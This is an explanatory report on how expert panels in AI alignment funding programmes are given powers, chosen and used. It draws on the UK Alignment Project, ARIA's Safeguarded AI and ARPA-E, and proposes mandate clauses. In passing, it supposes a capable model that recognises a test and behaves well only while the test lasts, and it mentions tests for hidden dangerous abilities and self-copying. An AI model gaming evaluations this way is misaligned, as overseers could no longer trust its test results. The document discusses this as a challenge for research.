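# Expert Panels in AI Alignment Research Programmes: Membership, Powers and the Judging of Progress

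## What an expert panel does in an alignment research programme

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. An alignment research programme is a set of projects funded or run together toward a stated goal, with a budget and a person in charge. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for such work, and they often appoint a panel of outside scientists, officials and other advisers. The powers of these panels vary widely, from choosing which projects get money to only commenting on a strategy that someone else has written.

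A recent case is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. It had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Few alignment programmes publish their panels' minutes, scores or declarations of interest, so much of the evidence on how well panels choose and judge research comes from other sciences.

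### Why alignment research is hard to judge

A modern AI model learns its behaviour in training, and nobody can fully predict what it will do in a new situation. Alignment researchers approach this problem in very different ways, as three of AISI's grants show. A team at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. Anyone ranking these three projects has to compare a prototype, a body of theory and a test of an algorithm.

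The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute is concerned about future models more powerful than any available now, and considers today's methods of training and control likely to be insufficient for them. A panel member who reads a good result on a present-day model must therefore also judge whether it will carry over to such models, with much less evidence. Suppose a team trains a small model to stop telling users false things that please them, and the rate of such answers falls from 30% to 3%. Even if the measurement is sound, it could mean little for a far more capable model, which might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

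The problem may also change during a project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI explained its grant to the Alignment Project by saying that future breakthroughs could "change the shape of the alignment problem". If so, a team may deliver everything it promised after its question has stopped mattering, or an unfashionable project may become important years after its grant ran out. Panels can rarely wait years to judge a project. In its first round, AISI recommended that projects last four to six months, though it would consider longer ones.

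Alignment researchers also have no agreed measure of success, whereas vaccine researchers can count infections. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the Alignment Project, has written that the goals of alignment may be simple to state but still need a great deal of research to make concrete. Two of his fellow advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, favour work toward provable guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has some stated property. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, values research that clarifies how severe the risks are as well as research that reduces them. These aims are compatible, but a proposal could do very well by Goldwasser's standard and contribute nothing by Shlegeris's.

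AISI's reviewers assess a proposal's relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability, and the capacity of its team. These five criteria are reasonable for assessing proposals, but a panel could not use them afterwards to judge whether any AI system had become better aligned.

Many of the people best qualified to judge alignment research work for AI companies or take money from them. Kolter is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, and chairs its safety and security committee. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) also listed Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, among the project's advisers. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project.

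Experts also move between AI companies, non-profits and government. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He then advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before joining OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). A programme that excluded everyone with a career like his would lose much of the available expertise, including people who have worked directly with the most capable models.

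OpenAI said its grant does not influence how the Alignment Project selects research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written before OpenAI joined, lets each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. Both can be true, since a funder may choose not to do so, but an applicant who reads the two statements cannot tell which funders scored the proposal.

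### Four jobs and four degrees of power

A panel can have any of four jobs:

- setting priorities, which means saying what questions the programme should pay for, ideally before anyone applies;
- selecting projects, which means reading proposals and choosing among them;
- judging progress, which means looking at the work of funded teams and saying whether it has achieved anything or deserves more money;
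- checking the programme's conduct, which means finding out whether its staff and panels followed the rules, for instance on conflicts of interest (ties that could sway a member's judgement, or that outsiders could reasonably think sway it).

Panel members with the same job can have different powers. Members who advise give opinions that the programme's managers can ignore without explanation. Members who recommend give a verdict on a particular case, which the decision-maker must receive before deciding but can reject. Members who decide make decisions that bind the programme. Members with the power to stop can halt a project, payment or award already under way.

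These four powers do not form a neat hierarchy with the power to stop projects at the top. A panel with no say over which projects begin might still be able to veto their continuation, and a board that picked 40 projects may never hear about them again.

The power to stop a project is more effective when the funder pays in stages. A funder that pays the whole grant on the first day gives up most of its leverage, whatever its rules allow. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones (results that the funder and the team agree in advance, and on which payment or continuation depends). If a team cannot complete its project, a formal review follows, and the funders may end the grant or ask for part of it back, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

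### The same ten people in an invented programme

A hypothetical programme has £20 million, enough for 20 projects at £1 million each. Two hundred teams apply, and staff cut the list to 40. Seven of the ten outside experts on the panel believe the programme puts too much into experiments on current models and too little into mathematical theory.

The timing of an advisory panel's meeting can determine whether its advice has any effect, even if the director is always free to ignore it. For example, a director might first convene a seven-member panel to advise on priorities a month after publishing the call for proposals. The call asked mainly for experiments, so only 30 of the 200 applications are theoretical. The panel argues for more theoretical work, but the allocation of funding doesn't change. If the panel had met two months before the call, the director could have added a paragraph inviting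 theoretical work, which might have brought in 80 theoretical applications.

The same ten people could instead select projects, with the power to recommend. They would see only the 40 proposals that the staff kept, six of which are theoretical. Even if they ranked all six at the top, theory would get only six of the 20 grants. If the director follows the ranking for 19 of those grants, full power to decide would give the panel control of only one more, and theory would still get six. Members who care about theory would do better to ask for a say in the shortlist.

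The Alignment Project's first round suggests that this is a practical concern. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI's own team handled the first stage and rejected around 700 applications. Another 41 were shortlisted but not funded.

A year into the invented programme, the panel concludes that eight projects are making no progress. If the panel can only advise, it writes a paragraph about each, and the director, who has spent a year defending those projects, may well keep them. If it can stop projects and half of each grant is still unpaid, stopping the eight frees £4 million for other work.

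Finally, suppose a panel responsible for checking conduct finds that a staff member scored a proposal they had helped a former colleague write. If the panel has the power to stop, it can freeze the award until somebody else has scored the proposal, but an advisory panel can only write a letter, whose effect depends largely on whether the panel may publish it.

A dispute outside alignment involved the same difference. Moran's *Europe voices concerns on changes to US federal grant rules* (2026) reports that European scientists added their objections to many thousands of others against proposed US rules on federal research grants. The rules would give political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, the final say on who gets funding, so reviewers could still read the same applications but their verdicts would count for less.

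### Telling the bodies apart

An advisory board is a group of outside experts who advise a programme on direction and priorities but cannot bind it. The seven advisers to the Alignment Project form one. Another is the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that the UK commissioned Bengio to chair. The panel's members advise the chair, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice.

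An assessment panel scores full proposals and recommends which to fund, and a selection board makes the final decision. These are separate bodies in the Alignment Project, which also has research sponsors. The sponsors are AISI staff experts who review first-stage applications and then help shortlisted applicants improve theirs, typically over about three weeks. AISI keeps sponsors off the assessment panel to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks strengthening a proposal is likely to want it funded.

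The names vary even within one programme. AISI refers to an assessment panel and a "Selection Board Panel" in its rules for applicants, but to "expert reviewers and a moderation board" in its announcement of the winners. These are probably the same two steps. The verb used for a body in the rules (reviews, recommends, determines) is a better guide to what it does than its title.

A programme director is one person with authority to choose, change and stop projects. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, works this way. When Nora Ammann took over its Safeguarded AI programme from David Dalrymple, ARIA (2026) wrote that limited time forces its directors to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising ones. The programme's revised statement of aims, *Safeguarded AI*, also appeared under Ammann's name. The same person therefore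 sets priorities, selects projects and judges progress, which makes decisions quick but relies heavily on one person's judgement. Yoshua Bengio joined the programme as "Scientific Director" (ARIA, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, 2024), but the programme director has authority over the projects.

An outside auditor checks conduct and does not help choose the research. Auditors are useful because they have no stake in the result and can see records that the public cannot. In internal review, by contrast, the people who ran the programme also judge its results. At the end of each Alignment Project grant, for example, AISI's own team reads the final report to see whether the researchers delivered the agreed outcomes.

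In the House of Lords in October 2026, the government was asked, among other things, what interests the Alignment Project's advisers had declared and what arrangements existed for recusal, a member's withdrawal from a discussion or decision because of a conflict of interest. The minister's answer addressed neither point, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). The advisers may well have made full declarations. If so, an auditor with access to the files could confirm it without publishing anyone's private affairs.

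### When people say that a panel directs a programme

A panel said to direct a research programme often only advises it. The UK government told the Lords, in an answer quoted by Kahl, that the Alignment Project's advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". At the launch, the government called the project "guided by" the board and announced that the project would offer grants, computing and venture capital. In the version published by the news site DIGIT, the board itself "will offer" all this. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the board leads the project.

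The board can still matter, because advisers who help write a programme's research priorities can affect every application that follows, as in the invented case. But AISI published its first call on the day the government announced the board, so the advisers could have shaped that call only if AISI had consulted them beforehand. Kahl found no public answer on whether it did.

The table gives the formal powers of some real bodies and the year each programme or report became public. The International AI Safety Report is there for comparison, since it funds no research.

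| Programme | Year | Type of panel | Formal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Advisory board | Advise the chair |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | 2024 | Programme director (one person) | Decide and stop |
| Alignment Project (AISI) | 2025 | Advisory board | Advise |
| Alignment Project (AISI) | 2025 | Assessment panel | Recommend |
| Alignment Project (AISI) | 2025 | Selection board | Decide |

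## Setting the mandate: what the panel may advise on, decide or stop

A panel's mandate is the written statement of its powers. Mandates differ greatly between two British public programmes. In AISI's Alignment Project, advisers, staff, reviewers and a board each handle a different part of the work, and no single person chooses the projects. In ARIA's Safeguarded AI, the programme director does most of the choosing, while outside reviewers give opinions and the chief executive approves the result.

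### How the Alignment Project divides its decisions

UK AISI wrote on the project's website that a team of expert advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) went further, describing the project as "led by" the advisory board. But AISI's rules for applicants give the advisers no part in selecting projects.

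If the advisers do have influence, it most likely comes through the research priorities, because reviewers check proposals against them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets these out as questions for each discipline. AISI acknowledges there that some fields get much more detail than others, largely because its own staff and collaborators had worked on them, and asks readers not to treat the detail as a sign of importance. Still, the detail helps applicants see what a reviewer would count as relevant, and those in thinly covered fields have to guess. An adviser from one of those fields could probably write the missing pages in a few days.

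Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Each team began with an expression of interest, a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. After staff had checked that a team was eligible, research sponsors judged the form against five criteria, which the UK AI Security Institute defined as follows:

- relevance: the research fits the project's objectives, ideally one of the published priorities, and the team understands the problem;
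- feasibility: the objectives and methods are clear, and the plan is realistic for the time and money;
- innovation: the approach is new and goes beyond small improvements to existing work;
- actionability: the work will have tangible outputs and a route to the people who could use them, such as AI developers and regulators;
- capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

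An application had to meet all five criteria. This gives a lot of power to whoever applies them, since one doubt is enough to reject a proposal. For example, a sponsor could fairly reject a repeat of a famous experiment on deceptive AI models for lack of novelty, even though it could be very useful. In the same document, though, the UK AI Security Institute told people who had attended its webinar that it would evaluate expressions of interest "holistically". An applicant with a brilliant idea but no obvious user for it could not have known whether failing one criterion would rule it out.

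Shortlisted teams had until 15 October to submit full proposals for the assessment panel to review. AISI promised that the panel would be independent of the sponsors, but did not promise independence from AISI itself. Its rules for applicants do not require any panel member to come from outside the institute.

AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid advocacy bias, but it expected funded teams to have monthly calls with their sponsor after the award. A sponsor who argued for a project may not be the best person to notice later that it is failing.

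The funders offer different terms and may also score applications by their own criteria. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Only some funders accept applications from companies. Two funders who agree about the quality of proposals could therefore fund different projects.

### Who made the cuts

The numbers that the UK AI Security Institute released with its first awards make it possible to compare how much each stage removed.

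| Stage | Who judged | Proposals in | Proposals kept | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression of interest | AISI staff | More than 800 | 101 | About 13% |
| Full proposal | Assessment panel and selection board | 101 | 60 | 59% |

Staff removed about 87% of the applications, and the panel and board then rejected about 40% of the rest. Staff turned away about 700 of the roughly 740 teams that got nothing.

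These figures somewhat overstate the staff's discretion, because some applications must have been ineligible or so weak that any reviewer would have rejected them. AISI gave no breakdown, but even if half of the 800 fell into that group, staff would have kept only one in four of the rest, a much smaller share than the three in five that survived the later stage.

Staff also had little time, as AISI's timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. If all 800 teams had used their full word limits, staff would have received nearly a million words. The timetable was set before AISI knew how many people would apply. AISI may have taken longer than planned, since it had intended to notify the winners in November but announced them in February. Its policy was to give unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so a team that a sponsor had misunderstood would not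 have found out.

An outside panel could check the first stage without reading every form. Staff could draw 50 of the 700 rejected forms at random, mix them with 20 from the shortlist, and give them to two outside reviewers who don't know which are which. If the reviewers would have shortlisted five of the 50, that suggests they would have shortlisted about 70 of the 700. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 30 to 150. Even 30 would be worth knowing about, since the shortlist has 101 proposals.

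The 59% success rate at the final stage, 60 of 101 proposals, does not necessarily mean the panel was lenient, because the sponsors had spent weeks improving these proposals and the budget had grown. The fund rose from £15 million at launch to £27 million by February 2026, or about £450,000 for each award. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects, and the panel would have had to turn down many good proposals instead of mostly weeding out the weakest.

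### Money that arrives after the vetting

OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover roughly 12 projects of average size. OpenAI denied influencing selection, writing in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the programme could support.

The timing supports this, because if reviewers had already assessed the proposals when OpenAI's money arrived, the company could hardly have changed the scores. The extra money would only have let the board fund proposals further down its list.

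The new funder's power depends, however, on who chooses the extra projects. If the board takes the next 12 proposals on the list, the funder has no power over selection, but if the funder can pick any 12 from the vetted pool, it has more power than most members of the assessment panel. OpenAI's statement suggests the first arrangement, but AISI's rules for applicants are unclear on this point and needed only one more sentence to settle it.

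### The second round

When they announced the first awards, both AISI and the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

This affects the teams that AISI rejected in 2025, because it had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in future rounds. It also shows a gap in the rules for applicants, which give the assessment panel, selection board and advisory board no part in deciding whether another round takes place. A second round of the same size would have been worth £27 million, as much as all the awards that the assessment panel and selection board had handled.

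### How ARIA's programme director chooses

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that aims to use mathematical proof to make AI systems and what they produce safe enough for critical uses such as running a power grid. It originally had three technical areas: building tools for writing and checking the mathematics, doing the machine learning, and applying the results in industry.

Under ARIA's (2024) general selection rules for its programmes, applicants first submit a concept paper of up to three pages. The programme director and at least one external reviewer read it, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. This is advice, and discouraged applicants can still submit a full proposal, but ARIA's staff reject concept papers that break the format or fall outside the programme's scope. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, the equivalent stage ended the process for some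 700 teams.

The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, review each full proposal. They score it on every criterion and then give it an overall score, which need not be the average. ARIA expects a good proposal to be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others, so a single low score does not rule a proposal out, whereas under AISI's rules it could.

After meeting the reviewers, the director draws up a set of projects, which ARIA calls a "hypothesis". ARIA tests it at a formal selection meeting, where the director has to justify the choices. The director may change them after the discussion, and the chief executive then gives final approval.

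ARIA wrote in its rules for the machine-learning area that "No technical reviewer has the power to advance or reject candidates". This gives its reviewers less formal power than the Alignment Project's assessment panel, whose recommendations go to a board. But under ARIA's general rules, an external reviewer sees proposals from the first stage, before most have been rejected.

The machine-learning rules also allow a proposal to be rejected early for poor quality only if the director and a technical member of staff each judge it independently and both agree. AISI could have used the same safeguard for its expressions of interest, though this would have required some extra reading.

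ARIA was less careful with its largest award, a single £18 million grant for the second phase of its machine-learning work. The rules required only two reviewers besides the director, compared with at least three for the first phase, which paid teams to prepare proposals. The second-phase reviewers would also have met the shortlisted applicants, which partly makes up for the smaller number.

### The cancelled £18 million

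In June 2025, when David Dalrymple still ran the programme that Ammann now directs, ARIA invited proposals for the £18 million grant. The grant would go to one non-profit in the UK, which would do all the machine-learning work in 2026 and 2027. Proposals of 30 to 50 pages were due by 1 October, and applicants had to find at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on their proposals.

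No one received the grant. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA released on 28 November 2025. He had told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the process so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, who also agreed.

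Dalrymple's remark about the deadline suggests that this conversation took place around the end of September, some two months before the interview came out.

His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also suggested rapid progress. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the new organisation to develop, so paying a special team to develop them would achieve much less than he had hoped.

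In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had moved to the mathematical tools. She also said the programme's aims had changed partly because governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified safeguards. ARIA dropped a planned second call for industrial applications and turned that part of the programme toward cybersecurity. Together, these changes affected every technical area.

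The forecast behind the cancellation has held up fairly well. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. This is strong evidence about programming in general, but weaker evidence that such models can do the work the new organisation would have done.

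The cancellation also left the long-term maintenance of the new tools unsettled. Under ARIA's original plan, the machine-learning organisation would approve the tools' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in 2027. In May 2026, Ammann still listed long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions. An outside reviewer with the original timetable might have asked about this before the cancellation.

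### What the outside advisers did

Yoshua Bengio had been the programme's scientific director since August 2024. ARIA described the role as giving scientific and strategic advice across the programme, with a particular focus on machine learning and applications, the two areas that ARIA later cancelled or redirected. An early ARIA notice about the £18 million grant had also said that Bengio and Dalrymple in particular would support the effort.

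Dalrymple's account of the cancellation mentions four people, including himself, who all worked for ARIA. He may have consulted Bengio or others and left it out of a short interview. But ARIA's description of the scientific director's role doesn't include a right to be consulted, so Bengio could have been bypassed without anyone breaking a rule. By the time Ammann had become programme director in 2026, the programme's published team list included no scientific director, but the list covers only the core team, so this doesn't prove that Bengio had left.

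The outside reviewers were in a similar position. ARIA's rules let them help assess proposals and attend the final selection meeting for the large grant. Once the director cancelled the call, the reviewers had nothing left to assess. The rules include no step for cancelling a call, so it is nobody's job to question a cancellation.

### Directors who overrule their reviewers

The best data on how much it matters if a director ignores outside experts come from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds high-risk energy technology. Its programme directors have much the same freedom as ARIA's. ARPA-E also collects outside reviews of every full proposal, so researchers can compare what the directors funded with what the reviewers liked.

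*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 to 2015. In most programmes, reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team and the management plan. Applicants could reply briefly to the reviewers' comments. The programme director then read everything and recommended projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agreed.

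About half of the funded projects had low review scores. If the agency had chosen by score alone, around ten projects in a programme of 20 would probably not have been funded.

ARPA-E's directors were also more likely to fund a proposal when the reviewers disagreed about it, especially if one of the reviewers championed it. For example, they would tend to prefer a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 to one with three scores of 3, although both average 3. They also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers described as "creative".

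On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the other funded projects on short-term measures of publications, intellectual property and engagement with the market. This suggests the directors did no obvious harm by departing from the scores. It does not show they chose better than the reviewers would have, because nobody can know how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have turned out. Perhaps the directors saw something the reviewers missed. Or perhaps the scores did little to predict short-term success, in which case a lottery among the reasonable proposals might have worked equally well.

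Kearney disclosed that he invests with a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded. The research also began as consulting work for a National Academies study of the agency. A reader deciding how much freedom to give a director should know both facts, though neither makes the numbers wrong.

Directors also get clearer feedback in energy research than in alignment. One ARPA-E programme aimed for electric car batteries that cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when the usual price was $800 to $1,200. A director who backs an unpopular battery design can compare its cost with that target. An alignment director who backs an unpopular theory may never get such a clear answer, and so has less chance to learn from a mistake. This makes it riskier for an alignment director to go against the panel, even if the director is sometimes right.

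ARPA-E's staff can also change projects after funding them. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), a study of how the agency manages risk, explains that staff may abandon a project or shrink or expand its budget and timeline, while most public funders intervene very little. ARIA used the same power on a larger scale when Dalrymple abandoned a whole area of work before it began.

### Speed and outside challenge

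The table compares who held each power in the two British programmes.

| Decision | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting priorities | AISI, with guidance from advisers | Programme director |
| Making the first cut | AISI staff | Programme director, with staff or an external reviewer |
| Scoring full proposals | Assessment panel | Programme director and other reviewers |
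| Choosing projects | Selection board | Programme director, with the chief executive's approval |
| Cancelling a call or round | No body named in the rules for applicants | Programme director and chief executive, in the 2025 case |

There is a good case for what ARIA did. If Dalrymple was right that he would probably fund nobody, carrying on would have wasted another two months of applicants' and reviewers' time. A committee might have kept going only because it had already announced the call. ARIA also explained publicly who made the decision and why, which is more than AISI did about its second round.

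The decision moved about 30% of the programme's budget, and by Dalrymple's account the only check was a call to the chief executive. At ARPA-E, the equivalent approval almost never changed anything. ARIA's chief executives may be stricter, but a busy superior who hears only the director's side is not well placed to object.

A short outside challenge would have taken little time or effort. ARIA could have paused the call, sent two independent experts a few pages on the proposed change, and given them ten working days to write the best objections. Those two weeks are about 2% of the two years the machine-learning work was due to last. Dalrymple could still have gone ahead after answering the objections in writing.

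This has drawbacks. The experts who know the field best may work with teams that stand to gain or lose the money, and news of the plan could leak. If directors treat the challenge as a formality, it will only add paperwork. Goldstein and Kearney's data can't show whether the challenge would improve decisions, because ARPA-E's reviewers commented on proposals and not on changes of strategy. Still, for a decision of this size, it seems reasonable to spend two weeks finding out whether the director has overlooked something.

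### Clauses for a written mandate

A few pages of rules can prevent most of these problems. The numbers below are starting points, and a small programme may want simpler rules.

1. List every major decision, including the research priorities, the criteria, the shortlist, the awards, large budget changes, and whether to stop a project, cancel a call or hold another round. Beside each one, write whether the panel advises, recommends, decides or can stop it. If the panel has no role, write that too.

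2. Send the panel the draft priorities and criteria at least six weeks before the call opens. Give members a date by which to comment and tell them which comments the programme accepted.

3. Require two people to agree, independently, before anyone rejects an application at the first stage. Give the panel a random sample of the rejected applications after each round, and let it publish what it finds.

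4. Require anyone who overrules the panel's recommendation to give written reasons within ten working days. The director keeps the freedom to disagree, but the panel can see whether the same kind of proposal keeps losing.

5. Keep each reviewer's original scores, even if they bind nobody. Without such records, Goldstein and Kearney could not have studied ARPA-E's choices. Keep a note of major changes of plan as well, because people move on: by May 2026, both Dalrymple and the chief executive who approved the cancellation had left the posts they held when they made it.

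6. Name the funders who may score proposals and publish their criteria. If more money arrives after the scoring, give it to the next proposals on the list unless the selection board publishes a reason for doing otherwise.

7. Bar staff who helped to write a proposal from scoring it, and have someone else join them in any decision about whether the project should continue.

8. Require a written outside challenge before any change that moves more than 10% of the programme's budget. In an emergency, such as a security risk, let the director act at once and hold the challenge within two weeks.

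9. Tell applicants in the call itself if the funder may cancel it. The cybersecurity call that now runs under Ammann does this well: ARIA warns that it may make no awards in a given cycle, and that it may pause the call or close it early. If applicants must do months of preparation, state whether the funder will pay for it.

10. Use the mandate's own verbs in public. If the board advises, press officers should not write that it leads.

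11. Set an end date for the panel's appointment, and have the panel and the programme review the mandate before renewing it. If the programme cancels a promised round, require it to tell the panel and past applicants why.

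## Choosing the members: which expertise, and how much

A panel's powers determine what its members need to know. Members who advise on priorities should be able to notice that a programme has overlooked a whole field, while those who score proposals must be able to find a mistake in a proof. A famous scientist may do one of these jobs well and the other badly, so it makes sense to write the mandate before choosing members.

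### Scientists, officials and consultants

Suppose a team proposes a test to detect whether an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability. A scientist who has built similar tests can say whether the method is likely to work on a new model and whether anyone has already tried it. An official can say whether any public body could use the result. For example, a regulator with no legal right to examine models before release could not run the test in time to matter. A software auditor would look for ways to cheat the test, and might discover that anyone with a password to the test server can change the scores.

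Scientists, officials and consultants all have blind spots. Scientists tend to overrate the questions that interest their own field, and many have never had to turn a finding into a rule that a civil servant can apply. Officials can rarely check a technical argument, so when two experts disagree they may side with the more confident one. Consultants answer the question in the contract, so a firm hired to audit the test server has little reason to mention that the test measures the wrong thing.

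A consultant usually fits better in a defined job with an end date than in a permanent seat on a panel. The British government took roughly this approach in 2023.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce's board

The Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, was a UK government team that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It named seven initial members of an advisory board in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

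Two of the members were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capital investor. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He also chaired ARIA and was helping to prepare the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November.

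This board was well placed to judge whether a test addressed a threat that the security services took seriously. Keast-Butler and Collins had presumably seen intelligence about who might misuse AI, which few professors see. If the Taskforce found something alarming, several members could have alerted ministers quickly.

The board was weaker on the science. If Bengio and Christiano had disagreed about whether a test was sound, the other five could hardly have settled it. The Taskforce gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as its main examples of risk, but none of the published biographies describes a biologist. Stokes-Lampard could explain how chatbots affect a doctor's daily work, but whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is a different subject. The officials could probably have borrowed a specialist from elsewhere in government if someone had noticed the need.

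Much of the Taskforce's expertise came from people who were not on the board. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became its research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, who ran a group at Cambridge working on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit. The Taskforce also formed partnerships with outside organisations:

- ARC Evals, a non-profit since renamed METR, was to help assess risks just beyond the most advanced models of the time. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help.
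- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity consultancy, was to study how advanced AI could affect security. Heidy Khlaaf led this work. She specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems and had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI.
- The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways of governing technology, lent the Taskforce its two founders to develop tests of AI's social effects.

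These arrangements suit narrow skills. Khlaaf could do far more in several months of full-time work than in occasional board meetings. But a contractor who works on one part of a programme doesn't see the others, and has no natural opportunity to say that the whole programme has the wrong priorities. A board could easily fix this by asking each contractor for a private conversation at the end of the job.

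The right mix of expertise on a board also depends on the staff. When Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair in June 2023, its parent department employed one researcher in advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in the subject. A programme whose staff can check the science can have a board of mostly generalists, but if the staff are generalists too, nobody will catch a technical mistake.

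### The Alignment Project's advisers

The Alignment Project also has seven advisers, and only Bengio was on both boards. The fields in the last column are judgements based on each adviser's post and research.

| Adviser | Post | Best placed to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Professor at Berkeley and research director at the Simons Institute | Cryptography and proofs that hold up against an attacker |
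| Andrea Lincoln | Assistant professor of computer science, Boston University | Algorithms and mathematical proofs |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Deep learning and the design of new AI systems |
| Zico Kolter | Head of the machine learning department, Carnegie Mellon | Machine learning experiments, especially on attacks |
| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive, Redwood Research | Experiments on controlling models that may misbehave |
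| Marcelo Mattar | Assistant professor of psychology and neural science, New York University | Comparisons of human and machine learning |
| Sydney Levine | Visiting research scientist, Google DeepMind | How people make moral judgements |

These people could give good advice on most of the technical work the project funds. Goldwasser and Lincoln could tell whether a claimed guarantee follows from its assumptions, and Kolter or Shlegeris could say whether those assumptions hold for any model a company would build. The Taskforce's board would have struggled with both questions.

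None of the seven is an economist, although AISI funded work in economics, including Bergemann and Morris's project on incentives. Goldwasser or Lincoln could check the mathematics in an economics proposal but might not know whether economists had abandoned one of its assumptions years earlier. The programme could appoint an economist as an eighth adviser or, more cheaply, ask two economists to comment on the relevant pages of the research agenda.

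The board has no serving official either. This matters less than it would for a charity, because AISI is part of the government and its staff can ask colleagues in other departments what they need. But an official from outside AISI could say more freely that nobody in their department would use a particular result.

According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) project deliberately concentrates on areas that AISI thinks AI safety researchers underrate. A board consisting only of established safety researchers would be an odd choice for that purpose because AISI thinks they undervalue those areas. This makes Mattar and Levine especially useful. Mattar, for instance, told AISI that cognitive science can help people anticipate how AI will change human thinking, a question that a computer scientist might not think to ask. AISI's website still has "TBC"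 next to Levine's name, although the government listed her as an adviser in 2025.

Advisers with different job titles can also have similar outlooks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists Lincoln as a research collaborator and Shlegeris as a board member. They may well disagree about many things, but someone looking for an independent view of ARC's kind of research would have to ask another adviser.

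Bengio's many roles raise a similar difficulty on a larger scale. He has advised the Taskforce and the Alignment Project, served as scientific director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, chaired the International AI Safety Report and founded LawZero. Each body had good reason to want him, but if he is wrong about a technical question, several programmes could make the same mistake, and they might take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

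### Nominations, open calls and search firms

How a programme finds its members has a large effect on what they know. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* reported in February 2024 that governments and international organisations had nominated the panel that advises Bengio on the International AI Safety Report. The panel began work that month with 32 members.

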